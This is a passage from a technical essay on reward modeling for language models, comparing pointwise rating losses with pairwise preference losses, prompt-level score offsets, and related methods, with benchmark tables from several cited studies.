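| 0 | −0.839 | −0.815 | −0.569 |
| 0.02 | −0.004 | +0.019 | +0.249 |
| 0.2 | −0.0002 | +0.009 | +0.125 |

If the rarer type never appears, differences within prompts carry no information about which type is better, so differencing fails badly. Ratings still help because the usual type varies from prompt to prompt. Once the rarer type appears even 2 percent of the time, the lower variance of regression on ratings gives it almost no advantage, and its bias can make it much worse.

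### A test with 1,000 prompts

Lee and colleagues then tested both methods on responses from a language model. They took 1,000 prompts from seven datasets and used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to generate 1,000 responses to each. A linear scorer took as input the same model's frozen internal representation of each response, averaged over its tokens. They trained the scorer on 800 prompts, with 2 to 512 labeled responses per prompt, and had it pick the best of the 1,000 responses to each of the other 200 prompts.

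With 64 or more labeled responses per prompt, differencing had significantly lower regret for each of the three reward models that supplied the labels. At 512 responses per prompt, it reduced regret by 9.7 percent with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama, 13.0 percent with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3 and 24.0 percent with ArmoRM. Labeling 64 responses to each of 800 prompts takes 51,200 labels. HelpSteer has four rated responses per prompt and HelpSteer2 has two, so these human-rated datasets are far below the 64 at which the advantage became clear.

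The labels also suit differencing unusually well. The Skywork models were trained on preferences, so their scores contain an arbitrary offset for each prompt, which is the b(x) in the theory. ArmoRM's weights vary with the prompt, which can have a similar effect. A linear scorer on frozen features can barely represent such offsets, but a fully trained reward model might learn much of them. Human raters' leniency could be smaller than these offsets, and human labels are noisier, which favors regression on ratings.

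In a smaller experiment, the researchers used both kinds of scorer to guide a search for solutions to competition mathematics problems. The search solved 16 of 100 problems with a Bradley–Terry version of differencing and 15 with regression on ratings. With a small neural network in place of the linear scorer, it solved 13 and 10, respectively. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

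### Reward models for single reasoning steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the whole, and usually learns from steps labeled correct or incorrect. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, argue that these models give too much credit to plausible but wrong steps, partly because most steps in the training data are correct. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B further on the same correct and incorrect steps with two losses: a pointwise cross-entropy loss, and a Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of steps that continue the same partial solution.

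The model originally accepted 69.34 percent of incorrect steps. After pointwise training it accepted 67.26 percent, and after pairwise training 61.75 percent.

However, counting accepted steps requires a cutoff, and the pairwise loss doesn't determine where scores lie relative to one. If pairwise training lowered all the scores, the model would accept fewer incorrect steps and reject more correct ones. Both changes occurred in a closely related run with 12,000 pairs, where the share of correct steps rejected rose from 4.27 to 7.10 percent and the share of incorrect steps accepted fell to 61.13 percent. The average of the two error rates improved from 36.8 to 34.1 percent, but the original cutoff was so lenient that a general drop in scores could have produced some of this improvement.

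A comparison over all cutoffs would settle the question. Agrawal and colleagues plot one for their full method, which adds harder pairs and presents them in order of difficulty. At a given rate of one kind of error, the method makes fewer errors of the other kind than the original model. But the plot does not isolate the effect of the loss, because it does not include a pointwise model trained on the same data.

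Agrawal and colleagues regard the absolute level of scores as a nuisance. In one of their examples, a correct step scores 0.85 and an incorrect one 0.80, which they count as mostly a success because the order is right. But at a cutoff of 0.5, the incorrect step is a false positive, the kind of error they set out to reduce. The level can also matter in guided search, one of the uses they test, because the search ranks partial solutions that have already diverged and the pairwise loss leaves each one's offset free. Their method still improved guided search, so the network evidently learned good enough offsets.

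### Rating-trained models on newer benchmarks

RewardBench no longer separates the best models. Wang and colleagues noted when they released HelpSteer3-Preference in 2025 that top scores exceeded 95 percent and that the benchmark contains cues that reveal the preferred answer. In its mathematics tasks, for example, the preferred answers use a different format from the rejected ones. GPT-4's judgments also determined the correct answers for part of the hard chat category, which favors reward models trained on those judgments.

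*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, February 2026) trained a reward model on 186,000 responses from real conversations. A language model inferred each user's satisfaction on a four-level scale, mainly from the user's next message, and the reward model learned these levels by ordinal regression. The table, which includes newer tests, compares this model with ArmoRM, which learned mostly from ratings, and with three models trained on preferences. In RM-Bench's hard comparisons, the worse response has the more appealing style. PPE Correctness and JudgeBench test whether a model can recognize correct answers.

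| Reward model | Labels | RewardBench | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard | PPE Correctness | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, 8B | Ratings | 90.4 | 80.4 | 55.8 | 60.6 | 59.7 |
| WildReward, 8B | Inferred satisfaction | 86.0 | 83.5 | 69.7 | 65.6 | 66.0 |
| InternLM2, 20B | Preferences | 90.2 | 79.4 | 62.8 | 63.0 | 64.3 |
| Skywork Gemma, 27B | Preferences | 94.3 | 88.9 | 42.1 | 61.9 | 66.5 |
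| INF-ORM, 70B | Preferences | 95.1 | 92.1 | 54.0 | 64.4 | 70.2 |

WildReward scores lowest of the five models on RewardBench but highest on hard RM-Bench comparisons, so a model trained on pointwise labels can rank responses well. The table cannot show that pointwise labels help, because the models also differ in size, training data and underlying language model. WildReward builds on Qwen3, which is newer than the language models the other four use.

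The HelpSteer3-Preference results suggest that training data can account for differences this large. Wang and colleagues trained two reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the same strength-weighted loss. The one trained on English preferences scored 92.1 on easy comparisons and 71.1 on hard ones, while the one trained on multilingual preferences scored 86.5 and 80.0. Both models scored higher overall (79.9 and 82.4) than WildReward, which averaged 77.2 over the three difficulty levels, but they have almost nine times as many parameters.

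### What pairwise accuracy cannot measure

Prompt offsets don't affect any of these benchmark scores, so a reward model that learns a correct offset from ratings doesn't score higher for it. The results above therefore don't measure the main thing that ratings can provide and same-prompt comparisons cannot.

More responses per prompt don't solve this. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), most tasks require the model to pick the one correct response out of four. A separate "Ties" category uses questions with several correct answers and tests whether every correct answer outscores every incorrect one, and whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. This tests the relative size of gaps, but only within one prompt.

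One alternative is to ask how often an acceptable response to any prompt outscores an unacceptable response to any other. This quantity is called ROC-AUC, and a tie counts as half. Suppose that users accept responses with a true quality above 1.5, which means both responses to A and neither response to B. The three score functions from the first section then separate completely:

| Score function | Better response scores higher within a prompt | Acceptable response outscores unacceptable one |
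|---|---|---|
| True quality | 100% | 100% |
| Each prompt's scores sum to zero | 100% | 50% |
| True quality, with B raised by 4 | 100% | 0% |

Peng and colleagues use this measure to test how well reward models predict whether users reacted positively or negatively to a response. WildReward does significantly better than conventional reward models. It has an advantage because it learned from the same kind of feedback, including any leniency that users share.

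### Training with and without the average rating

The most direct evidence comes from Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, who trained models that differed only in how they used each prompt's average rating. They started from Qwen3 with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters and used HelpSteer's groups of four rated responses. One version used the full squared error. Another dropped the term for the average, leaving a regression on rating differences within each prompt. A third kept the term but swapped the average ratings between prompts. Each version then selected the top 30 percent of responses across 1,123 unseen prompts.

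They also ran the experiment with pairs from HelpSteer2 and added a Bradley–Terry model. The table shows the results for the larger Qwen3 model, averaged over five training runs. Selected helpfulness is measured on the 0-to-4 scale and shown relative to the version with correct averages.

| Training | Pairwise accuracy, HelpSteer | Selected helpfulness, HelpSteer | Pairwise accuracy, HelpSteer2 | Selected helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
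|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct averages | 75.3% | – | 68.1% | – |
| No averages | 76.1% | −0.118 | 65.0% | −0.060 |
| Swapped averages | – | −0.111 | 66.4% | −0.078 |
| Bradley–Terry | – | – | – | −0.180 |

On HelpSteer, a developer who chose by pairwise accuracy would pick the model without averages, which selects worse responses. The same was true of the smaller Qwen3 model. The differences are modest, but the version with correct averages selected better responses than each of the other versions in every matched pair of runs.

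The accuracy figures fit the theory of Lee and colleagues, though two datasets are too few to establish the pattern. HelpSteer has more responses per prompt than HelpSteer2, and about a quarter of the variance in its ratings lies between prompts, compared with almost none in HelpSteer2. In that theory, both facts favor differencing for ranking within a prompt, and differencing is slightly more accurate on HelpSteer. On HelpSteer2, regression on ratings is 3 points more accurate.

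Among the six larger public reward models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested on HelpSteer, those trained on ratings also did better than those trained on preferences. The responses selected by the three rating-trained models averaged 3.28 to 3.33 for helpfulness, while those selected by the three preference-trained models averaged 3.20 to 3.27. Random selection would average 2.83. Part of the difference may arise because the training data for ArmoRM, one of the rating-trained models, included HelpSteer's own ratings. WildReward, which Peng and colleagues designed for scores that are comparable across prompts, reached 3.24, no better than the preference-trained models.

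Per-prompt offsets were useful even in the models trained on preferences. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted each prompt's average score over twelve reference responses, the average helpfulness of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points across all six models, and a preference-trained model had the largest drop.

HelpSteer's ratings can't show whether those offsets reflected quality or the raters' leniency. A test on IFEval avoids this problem because IFEval's prompts contain instructions a program can check, such as a required format. Subtracting the reference scores lowered the share of selected responses that followed all instructions by 6 to 11 percentage points, again for all six models.

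## What happens when pointwise and pairwise losses are combined?

Adding a pointwise loss on ratings to a pairwise loss on comparisons may combine their benefits, since ratings fix the level of a prompt's scores and comparisons can sharpen the ranking within it. Wang and colleagues instead trained on ratings first and preferences afterwards, which produced an accurate model but erased the ratings' zero point. Whether a combined loss has a meaningful zero depends on where its pointwise labels come from. If they come from the same comparisons as the pairwise loss, the pointwise loss only adds another convention for where zero lies, and it can distort the score gaps that the comparisons identify.

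### Pointwise terms without pointwise labels

Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, describe Eurus-RM-7B, a reward model for mathematics, coding and logic problems that dates from 2024. Writing r⁺ and r⁻ for the scores of the preferred and rejected solutions, its loss for a pair is

−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) − log σ(r⁺) − log σ(−r⁻).

The first of the three terms is the Bradley–Terry loss. The other two push the preferred solution's score above zero and the rejected solution's score below zero. Hong and colleagues tested this combined loss as BT-DR and found that it produced less accurate reward models than the Bradley–Terry loss alone.

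The idea of combining the losses came from training policies. Yuan and colleagues compared DPO with KTO and NCA on reasoning tasks. DPO lowered the policy's average benchmark score from 46.5 to 44.5, while KTO and NCA raised it to 48.8 and 48.1. At the end of training, the average reward of the preferred solutions was −1.26 under DPO, 0.4 under KTO and 0.16 under NCA. They inferred that the absolute level of the reward matters for reasoning, where few of the possible answers are correct.

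Three methods provide little evidence for a correlation, and the inference doesn't easily apply to a separate reward model. In DPO, a negative reward on a correct solution means that the policy has become less likely to write that solution than it was before training. Zero has no such built-in meaning in a separate reward model, so a score of −1.26 on a correct solution is harmless if the incorrect ones score even lower.

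The pointwise terms did improve accuracy on RewardBench, especially on reasoning:

| Loss on the reasoning pairs | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry only | 96.4 | 59.9 | 79.5 | 77.5 | 78.3 |
| Pointwise terms only | 96.8 | 58.5 | 83.8 | 84.2 | 80.8 |
| Both | 96.5 | 65.3 | 80.7 | 87.0 | 82.4 |

The version with only the pointwise terms did best on two other tests of agreement with human judgments, scoring 81.9 percent on AutoJ and 79.6 percent on MT-Bench, compared with 80.7 and 79.4 percent for the full loss. The paper gives one figure per version, so the smaller differences may be noise.

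Yuan and colleagues applied the pointwise terms only to their reasoning data, about 460,000 pairs that each contain one correct and one incorrect solution. They used the Bradley–Terry term alone for 340,000 general pairs from UltraFeedback and 3,000 safety pairs. Hong and colleagues applied the pointwise terms to UltraFeedback responses, where the rejected response may still be good, which could explain why their result was worse.

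### What the added terms estimate

Suppose that a response wins W of its comparisons and loses L. Since σ(−r) = 1 − σ(r), the pointwise terms contribute

−W log σ(r) − L log(1 − σ(r)).

The derivative with respect to r is (W + L)σ(r) − W, which is zero when

σ(r) = W/(W + L).

On their own, the added terms therefore make σ(r) equal to the response's win rate against the particular responses it was compared with. A score of zero means that the response won half of its comparisons, whether or not it is acceptable.

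In the running example, the better response to each prompt wins 73.1 percent of the time, so for both A and B the better response scores 1 and the worse one scores −1. A's worse response has quality 2 but scores −1 because its only opponent has quality 3. Against an opponent of quality 0, it would have won 88 percent of the time and scored 2.

Win rates can mislead even within a prompt. For example, a prompt might have four responses of quality 3, 2, 1 and 0, with raters comparing only adjacent responses, each pair equally often. The two middle responses both win half of their comparisons, so the pointwise terms score the four responses 1, 0, 0 and −1. The Bradley–Terry term recovers all three one-unit gaps because it accounts for the strength of each opponent. If raters compared the second-best response with the best one twice as often as with the third, its pointwise score would be −0.31,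 lower than the third's.

A score of zero is more meaningful in the reasoning data, where the preferred solution is correct and the rejected one is not. The pointwise terms then work like the yes-or-no labels for mathematical solutions, except that every problem contributes one correct solution for each incorrect one. To achieve this balance, Yuan and colleagues sampled up to 20 attempts at a time, switched to stronger models if none succeeded, and finally showed the model the answer.

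Because of this balance, the scores don't reflect how hard each problem is. Suppose that a policy solves one problem in 5 percent of its attempts and another in 95 percent, and that the reward model scores a solution to each whose features are equally common among correct and incorrect attempts. Both solutions score 0, but their chances of being correct are 5 and 95 percent. The prompt offset is therefore still wrong for uncertain cases. A reward model that reliably recognizes correct solutions would not have this problem, since its scores would be far from zero.

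The labels in the reasoning data also never contradict each other, so they don't limit the scores. The model card from OpenBMB, the group that released the model, includes an example where two responses score 47.4 units apart. If that gap is read as log-odds, the rejected response would win about once in 4 × 10²⁰ comparisons.

### Two losses, two gaps

When raters disagree about a pair, the pairwise and pointwise terms of the loss are lowest at different score gaps. On prompt A, the Bradley–Terry term is lowest at a gap of 1, because σ(1) = 0.731, while the pointwise terms are lowest at scores of 1 and −1, a gap of 2.

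By symmetry, the best compromise has scores of a and −a. Setting the derivative of the combined loss to zero gives

σ(2a) + σ(a) = 2 × 0.731 = 1.462.

The solution is a ≈ 0.685, so the gap is about 1.37. Under a Bradley–Terry model, these scores imply that raters prefer the better response with probability 0.80 instead of 0.73. More data would not correct the error, because both loss terms already use the exact preference rate.

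A smaller weight on the pointwise terms reduces the distortion, and at a weight of 0.1 the gap is 1.05. With one pair per prompt and freely set scores, any positive weight still centers the pair exactly on zero, so a developer who wants only a shared zero within each prompt gains nothing from the larger weight. The pair-sum penalty also centers the pair on zero, and it doesn't change the gap.

### The same conflict in search and advertising

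Search engines and advertising systems need both a ranking and a meaningful score. An ad auction, for example, uses predicted click rates to order ads and set prices. *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (Bai, Jagerman and colleagues, 2022) traces the combination of regression and ranking losses to Sculley (2010). It also describes a version for deep networks by Yan and colleagues (2022), which kept scores from drifting without limit during repeated training.

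That version adds a logistic loss on each item's clicks to a softmax loss over the list of results for a query. If P_i is the probability of a click on item i and s_i is its score, the logistic loss is lowest at

s_i = log P_i − log(1 − P_i),

while the softmax loss is lowest at

s_i = log P_i + any constant for the query.

The free constant plays the same role here as the prompt offset, and the logistic loss determines it from the click labels, each of which concerns a single item. But the two losses still lead to different gaps between scores. Suppose that raters accept A's responses with probabilities of 0.818 and 0.622, as in the earlier example of accept-or-reject labels. The logistic loss is minimized by scores of 1.5 and 0.5, a gap of 1, while the softmax loss is minimized by a gap of log(0.818/0.622) = 0.27.

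Bai and colleagues repair the conflict by changing what the ranking loss compares. Their loss uses the shares

σ(s_i) / Σ_j σ(s_j)

instead of the softmax shares, and is lowest when these equal P_i / Σ_j P_j. Scores that satisfy the logistic loss satisfy this condition automatically. For A, scores of 1.5 and 0.5 give the better response a share of 0.568, exactly its share of the acceptance probabilities. Both losses now have their minimum at the same scores.

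Bai and colleagues compared the losses on three public search datasets, labeling any relevant document as positive. Each entry in the table shows NDCG@10, which measures the quality of the top ten results (higher is better), followed after the slash by the log loss of the predicted probabilities (lower is better).

| Training loss | Web30K | Yahoo | Istella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic only | 0.463 / 0.600 | 0.685 / 0.430 | 0.656 / 0.061 |
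| Softmax only | 0.458 / 23.8 | 0.699 / 16.0 | 0.684 / 60.6 |
| Softmax, scores rescaled afterwards | 0.458 / 0.610 | 0.699 / 0.504 | 0.684 / 0.063 |
| Logistic plus softmax | 0.467 / 0.624 | 0.701 / 0.463 | 0.686 / 0.064 |
| Logistic plus compatible ranking loss | 0.468 / 0.603 | 0.705 / 0.419 | 0.690 / 0.063 |

On all three datasets, the compatible version ranks best and predicts better than the conflicting sum. Even the conflicting sum ranks slightly better than either of its parts, so the conflict does less harm than one might expect from the algebra. Rescaling the softmax scores afterwards fixes most of the log loss but never matches the logistic loss, probably in part because a shared rescaling cannot remove an offset that differs between queries.

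On YouTube's search data, both combinations improved ranking over the existing click model by similar amounts, but the conflicting sum made click predictions worse on both measures. The compatible version worsened log loss by 0.03 percent and improved the other measure by 0.22 percent. In a live test with millions of users, it raised the share of searches that led to a click by 0.66 percent, and YouTube adopted it.

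A similar repair would work for Eurus-RM's loss on isolated pairs. If the Bradley–Terry term used half the gap, scores of 1 and −1 would give σ(2/2) = 0.731, and both parts of the loss would be at their minimum. This would correct only the gap; zero would still mark the midpoint of the pair, because there are no labels on single responses to move it.

### Separate heads for preferences and ratings

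A reward model can also avoid the conflict by giving each loss its own output. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, do this with SMORM, in which one language model feeds two linear heads. With h(x,y) for the hidden vector, w_S for the weights of the preference head and w_k for the weights of the output that predicts attribute k, the loss is

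− average of log σ(w_S·h(x,y⁺) − w_S·h(x,y⁻)) + average of Σ_k (w_k·h(x,y) − z_k)²,

where z_k is the response's rating on attribute k. The preference pairs and the rated responses can come from different datasets. At test time, a developer can use the preference head, the mean of the rating outputs, or the average of those two numbers.

The ratings fix the zero point of the rating head. The loss still uses only differences between the preference head's scores for responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of that head's scores for a prompt doesn't change the loss. Sharing features between the heads may give the preference head more sensible offsets, but the loss doesn't enforce this.

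Averaging the heads can therefore bring the free offset back. Suppose the rating head has learned 3 and 2 for prompt A and 1 and 0 for prompt B. The preference head gives the same scores for A but scores B four units too high, at 5 and 4. The averages are then 3 and 2 for both prompts, which erases the two-unit difference between them. An error of more than four units would put B ahead. Preference scores can also span a much wider range than ratings from 0 to 4 and so dominate the average. A developer who needs a fixed cutoff should apply it to the rating head alone.

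### What the SMORM theorems establish

Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why the preference head alone performs about as well as the average of both heads. Let r_s be the preference score and r_m the mean of the predicted ratings. The theorem assumes that

- hidden vectors have bounded length;
- the hidden vectors of rated responses, and the differences between hidden vectors within preference pairs, vary in every direction;
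- the ratings, taken together, do not correlate negatively with the preference score.

Once both heads have reached their optimum, there are constants c and ε such that, for every prompt and response,

r_m(x,y) ≥ c·r_s(x,y) − ε.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a high preference score guarantees a respectable average rating. But any two bounded scores satisfy an inequality of this form if ε is large enough. The guarantee weakens as ε grows, and the paper does not estimate ε. In the example above, with c = 1, ε must be at least 4 to cover the misplaced offset on B. A's better response is then guaranteed a rating of at least −1, although its actual rating is 3.

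The proof also treats both losses as squared errors and solves for the heads with the hidden vectors held fixed. It would apply to two heads trained separately on a frozen language model, so it doesn't explain any benefit of joint training.

According to a second theorem, joint training with enough data gives each head a lower mean squared error than training it alone, because both datasets carry information about the same parameters. This is plausible when one set of parameters can fit both kinds of label, which the theorem assumes. The theorem also ignores errors that no amount of data would remove.

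Zhang and colleagues show that a small squared error in the scores implies a small error in the preference probabilities. The reverse is false, because an incorrect prompt offset adds squared error without changing any preference probability.

### Best-of-n and PPO with SMORM

The experiments are stronger evidence than the theorems, at least for ranking responses to the same prompt. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models based on Gemma-2B, a small open language model, on 80,000 preference pairs from Skywork and the HelpSteer2 ratings of responses that also appear in those pairs. They then used prompts from a different collection, Unified-Feedback, to test whether optimizing against each reward model also raised the score given by a larger "gold" model trained on that collection.

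The best-of-n test used up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The PPO test trained a Gemma-2B policy on 20,000 prompts with no KL penalty, which makes reward hacking more likely. In both tests, SMORM's preference head and the average of its heads each produced higher gold scores than every alternative.

As an alternative to joint training, Zhang and colleagues trained a preference model and a rating model separately and averaged their scores. This helped in PPO, but in best-of-n sampling it did worse than the preference model alone because the rating model was weak. Joint training avoided that problem, so its benefit does not come simply from averaging two kinds of score. With a larger reward model, based on Mistral-7B, the ordinary preference model no longer showed clear reward hacking on these prompts, although SMORM still did better.

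Zhang and colleagues also tracked five attributes of the policy's responses during PPO. When the ordinary preference model supplied the reward, complexity and verbosity rose while helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. When SMORM's preference head supplied it, all five rose. But SMORM's own rating head measured the attributes, and it shares its features with the preference head, so the second result is partly circular.

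### Accuracy of the two heads

Joint training improved both heads on RewardBench. The ratings came from HelpSteer2 in the runs with 40,000 preference pairs and from UltraFeedback in the runs with 400,000.

| Base model and preference pairs | Preferences only | Preference head, joint training | Ratings only | Rating head, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, 40,000 | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
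| Gemma-2B, 400,000 | 68.2 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Mistral-7B, 40,000 | 68.5 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 79.9 |
| Mistral-7B, 400,000 | 76.3 | 79.8 | 76.3 | 80.7 |

With joint training, the preference head gained 3.5 to 9.3 points and the rating head gained 4.4 to 13.9. Part of the gain comes from extra data, since the joint models were trained on both datasets and the others on only one. The strongest competing method, which adds a text-generation loss to the preference loss, scored 0.3 to 1.5 points below the joint preference head.

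The ratings-only models are also weak baselines. A score of 50.6 is no better than guessing, and on HelpSteer2, taking the plain mean of all outputs gives verbosity as much weight as correctness. Wang and colleagues' much larger regression models did far better.

In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the same data for both losses. They converted HelpSteer2's ratings into preference pairs and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on both the ratings and the pairs. The rating head reached 56.8 percent, compared with 51.3 percent when trained on ratings alone. With UltraFeedback, the figures were 56.3 and 50.0 percent. The gains suggest that the pairwise loss helps even when it adds no new judgments, but models that score this close to chance are weak evidence for a general conclusion.

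The paper's abstract reports that a 7-billion-parameter SMORM outperforms a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same ratings. The models scored 89.0 and 88.8, a difference well within sampling error, and SMORM was also trained on 40,000 preference pairs. For this comparison, Zhang and colleagues combined the rating outputs using weights that depend on the prompt, as in ArmoRM, and trained those weights with a Bradley–Terry loss. The combined score can therefore have a prompt offset even though the individual ratings do not.

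The preference pairs seem to make the rating head less sensitive to style. On RM-Bench comparisons where both responses have the same style, the predicted difference in complexity should be near zero. Its variance across pairs was 1.29 when training used ratings alone and 0.11 with joint training. The predicted difference in helpfulness grew from 0.08 to 0.43 in favor of the correct response.

Zhang and colleagues varied the weight of the rating loss from 0.01 to 10, and the balance between the losses mattered little over most of that range. The rating head performed slightly worse than a separately trained rating model at a weight of 0.01, and the preference head performed slightly worse than a separately trained preference model at 10. But all of these tests compare responses to the same prompt, so they don't show whether adding preference pairs preserves the differences in the rating head's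 scores between prompts.

### Written scores trained on pairs

Some recent reward models score responses on a fixed scale without training on human ratings. In *PaTaRM*, Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) use only preference data to train a language model that reads one response, writes criteria for judging it, and then scores it out of 10.

For each pair, the model writes several judgments of each response. A judgment of the preferred response gets a reward if its score exceeds the rejected response's average score. The reward is 1.2 for a lead of up to two points and 1.4 for a larger one. Judgments of the rejected response get rewards in the same way if their scores are below the preferred response's average. Reinforcement learning then makes the rewarded judgments more likely.

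Away from the ends of the scale, these rewards depend only on the gap between the two scores, so scores of 9 and 6 earn the same reward as scores of 4 and 1. The absolute level of the scores comes from the written rubric in the prompt and from what the language model already associates with a 7 or an 8. For chat, the rubric reserves 8 to 10 for a full, accurate and well-structured answer and 0 to 2 for one that is off-topic or seriously incomplete. Before reinforcement learning, Jian and colleagues also trained the model to imitate the judgments of a larger language model, Qwen2.5-72B, on about 17,800 pairs.

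Reinforcement learning moved the scores away from their starting level:

| Model and stage | Average score, preferred | Average score, rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before | 7.77 | 4.54 | 3.22 |
| 8B, after | 6.66 | 2.04 | 4.62 |
| 14B, before | 7.91 | 4.38 | 3.53 |
| 14B, after | 6.74 | 2.58 | 4.16 |

Jian and colleagues present these figures as evidence that the model does not widen the gap by raising scores without limit. The figures also show that the overall level of the scores is not fixed. With the same responses and rubric, an average preferred response would have passed a cutoff of 7 before reinforcement learning but failed it afterwards.

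The criteria can also vary between responses to one prompt. In an example about cleaning a showerhead, the model scored the preferred answer on usefulness, simplicity and safety and gave it 8.3 overall. It scored the rejected answer on comprehensiveness as well, giving it only 4 out of 10 on that criterion and 4.8 overall. The preferred answer probably deserved the higher score, but the two scores don't measure quite the same things.

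Compared with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on the same pairs, the method ranks responses slightly worse on RewardBench but much better on RM-Bench. With Qwen3-8B, it scored 84.3 on RewardBench, against 86.3 for the Bradley–Terry model, and 78.7 on RM-Bench, against 70.3. With Qwen3-14B, it scored 87.2 against 89.9 on RewardBench and 80.3 against 70.9 on RM-Bench. Before this training, the two Qwen3 models already scored 71.0 and 73.2 on RM-Bench when asked for a rating, so the ability to reason before scoring explains much of the advantage over the Bradley–Terry models.

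An experiment with corrupted labels also shows how much PaTaRM relies on its language model's earlier training. Jian and colleagues flipped half of the preference labels at random, so the labels carried no information about quality. The Bradley–Terry model's accuracy fell to chance, while PaTaRM's dropped and then recovered. That recovery must come from the earlier training, which is also the main source of the absolute level of PaTaRM's scores.

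### Probabilities over a rating scale

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* shows more precisely what pairs can and cannot determine about a rating scale. Its reward model reads off the probabilities that a language model gives to the digits 1 to 9 as the next word, and rescales them to add up to one. If p⁺(s) and p⁻(s) are the resulting probabilities of rating s for the preferred and rejected responses, the model assumes that

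P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = Σ_s p⁺(s) · Σ_{t<s} p⁻(t).

Training maximizes the log probability that a rating drawn for the preferred response is higher than one drawn for the other. The final reward is the average rating.

On prompt A, where raters prefer the better response 73.1 percent of the time, very different ratings reach the lowest possible loss:

| Rating of A's worse response | Rating of A's better response | Average, worse | Average, better | Expected loss |
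|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 3 with probability 0.731, otherwise 1 | 2 | 2.46 | 0.582 |
| Always 8 | 9 with probability 0.731, otherwise 7 | 8 | 8.46 | 0.582 |
| Always 8 | 9 with probability 0.731, otherwise 1 | 8 | 6.85 | 0.582 |

The same pair scores near one end of the scale in the first row and near the other end in the second. In the third row, the model predicts every preference correctly, but the worse response has the higher average rating. A bounded scale with named steps therefore doesn't determine the level of a prompt's scores, and here it doesn't guarantee the order of the average ratings either. A language model that starts with sensible ratings is unlikely to end up in the third row, but only because of where it starts.

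The researchers had experts select 100 clearly good and 100 clearly bad responses. A 32-billion-parameter model trained only on pairs generally rated the good ones above 5 and the bad ones below 5. The model had already learned from ordinary text what high and low digits mean, and training on pairs pushed the ratings further apart.

Three quality labels anchor the scale: good (ratings of 7 to 9), normal (4 to 6) and bad (1 to 3). In its simplest form, the loss depends only on the probability that both responses' ratings fall in their labeled ranges and that the preferred response's rating is higher. If the two labels differ, all ratings in the correct range are equally good, so training stops separating the responses once both ratings are in range. The final version, region flooding tuning, widens the target region so that a higher rating for the preferred response and a lower one for the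 rejected response still reduce the loss.

In the running example, labeling both of A's responses "good" and both of B's "bad" would separate the two prompts, as long as annotators apply the same standard to both.

The labels made the 32-billion-parameter model's confidence more accurate. When the original language model sorted RewardBench responses into the three levels, its calibration error, the average difference between its confidence and how often it was right, was 26.7 percent. Training on pairs reduced the error to 10.6 percent, and adding the labels reduced it to 5.2 percent. The share of responses placed in the correct level rose from 70 to 81 and then to 91 percent. Part of the improvement from pairs alone may be due to the benchmark, because a model that rates preferred responses high and rejected ones low will often be right if most preferred responses are good and most rejected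 ones are bad.

The effect on ranking was small and mixed. Adding the labels lowered the same model's pairwise accuracy on RewardBench from 91.3 to 88.9 percent but raised its average on three other benchmarks from 68.5 to 68.9. The researchers suspect errors in the labels, which an AI system assigned and people only lightly corrected. With more careful human labels for role-playing conversations, pairwise accuracy rose from 71.3 to 72.1 percent. The loss also works on pairs without level labels, and adding an equal number of unlabeled general pairs to the role-playing data raised accuracy to 75.8 percent.

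## How little absolute information is enough to fix the zero point?

Comparisons between responses to the same prompt already measure the gaps between their scores, so each prompt lacks only one number, its offset. Rating every response is an expensive way to supply it. A developer could instead keep the comparisons and add yes-or-no judgments on one response per prompt, or a few comparisons between responses to different prompts. Either would fix the offsets if raters were free of noise, but real raters are noisy, so it takes dozens of labels per prompt unless the model can apply what it learns from one prompt to another.

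### Accept-or-reject labels

The simplest addition is to ask raters whether they would accept a response, and to assume that

P(accept) = σ(r(x,y) − τ),

with the same threshold τ for every prompt. The log-odds of acceptance then equal the score's distance from the threshold. As in the ordinal model, one constant stays free for the whole dataset, and a developer can set τ to zero by convention.

In the running example, suppose the threshold is 1.5 and raters judge only A's worse response and B's better one. They accept A's response 62.2 percent of the time and B's 37.8 percent, which gives log-odds of 0.5 and −0.5. The comparisons put the two responses in each pair one unit apart, so A's better response must score 1.5 and B's worse response −1.5. All four scores are now the correct distances apart, although raters judged only two of the responses.

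Like full ratings, these labels cannot separate response quality from rater leniency. If raters require a quality of 2.5 on prompt A but only 0.5 on prompt B, the responses to each prompt get scores of 0.5 and −0.5.

The formula also assumes that raters' acceptability labels are as noisy as their comparisons. If raters are twice as inconsistent about what is acceptable, the two log-odds above shrink to 0.25 and −0.25, and A's average lead over B appears to be 1.5 units instead of 2. A developer can check the assumption by collecting acceptability labels on both responses to some prompts. The two responses' log-odds of acceptance should differ by as much as the comparisons imply. If they don't, adding one noise parameter for the whole dataset corrects for this.

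### Raters who can reject every response

Raters can also give both kinds of information in one answer. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, add an "outside option" to each comparison, which lets the rater reject all the responses. They borrow the idea from economic models of consumer choice, where a shopper may buy nothing. Writing R for a response's score relative to the outside option, the probability of choosing response i is

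exp(R_i) / (1 + Σ_j exp(R_j)),

and the 1 in the denominator stands for rejection. With a threshold of 1.5 on both prompts, raters would answer as follows:

| Prompt | Choose the better response | Choose the worse response | Reject both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62.9% | 23.1% | 14.0% |
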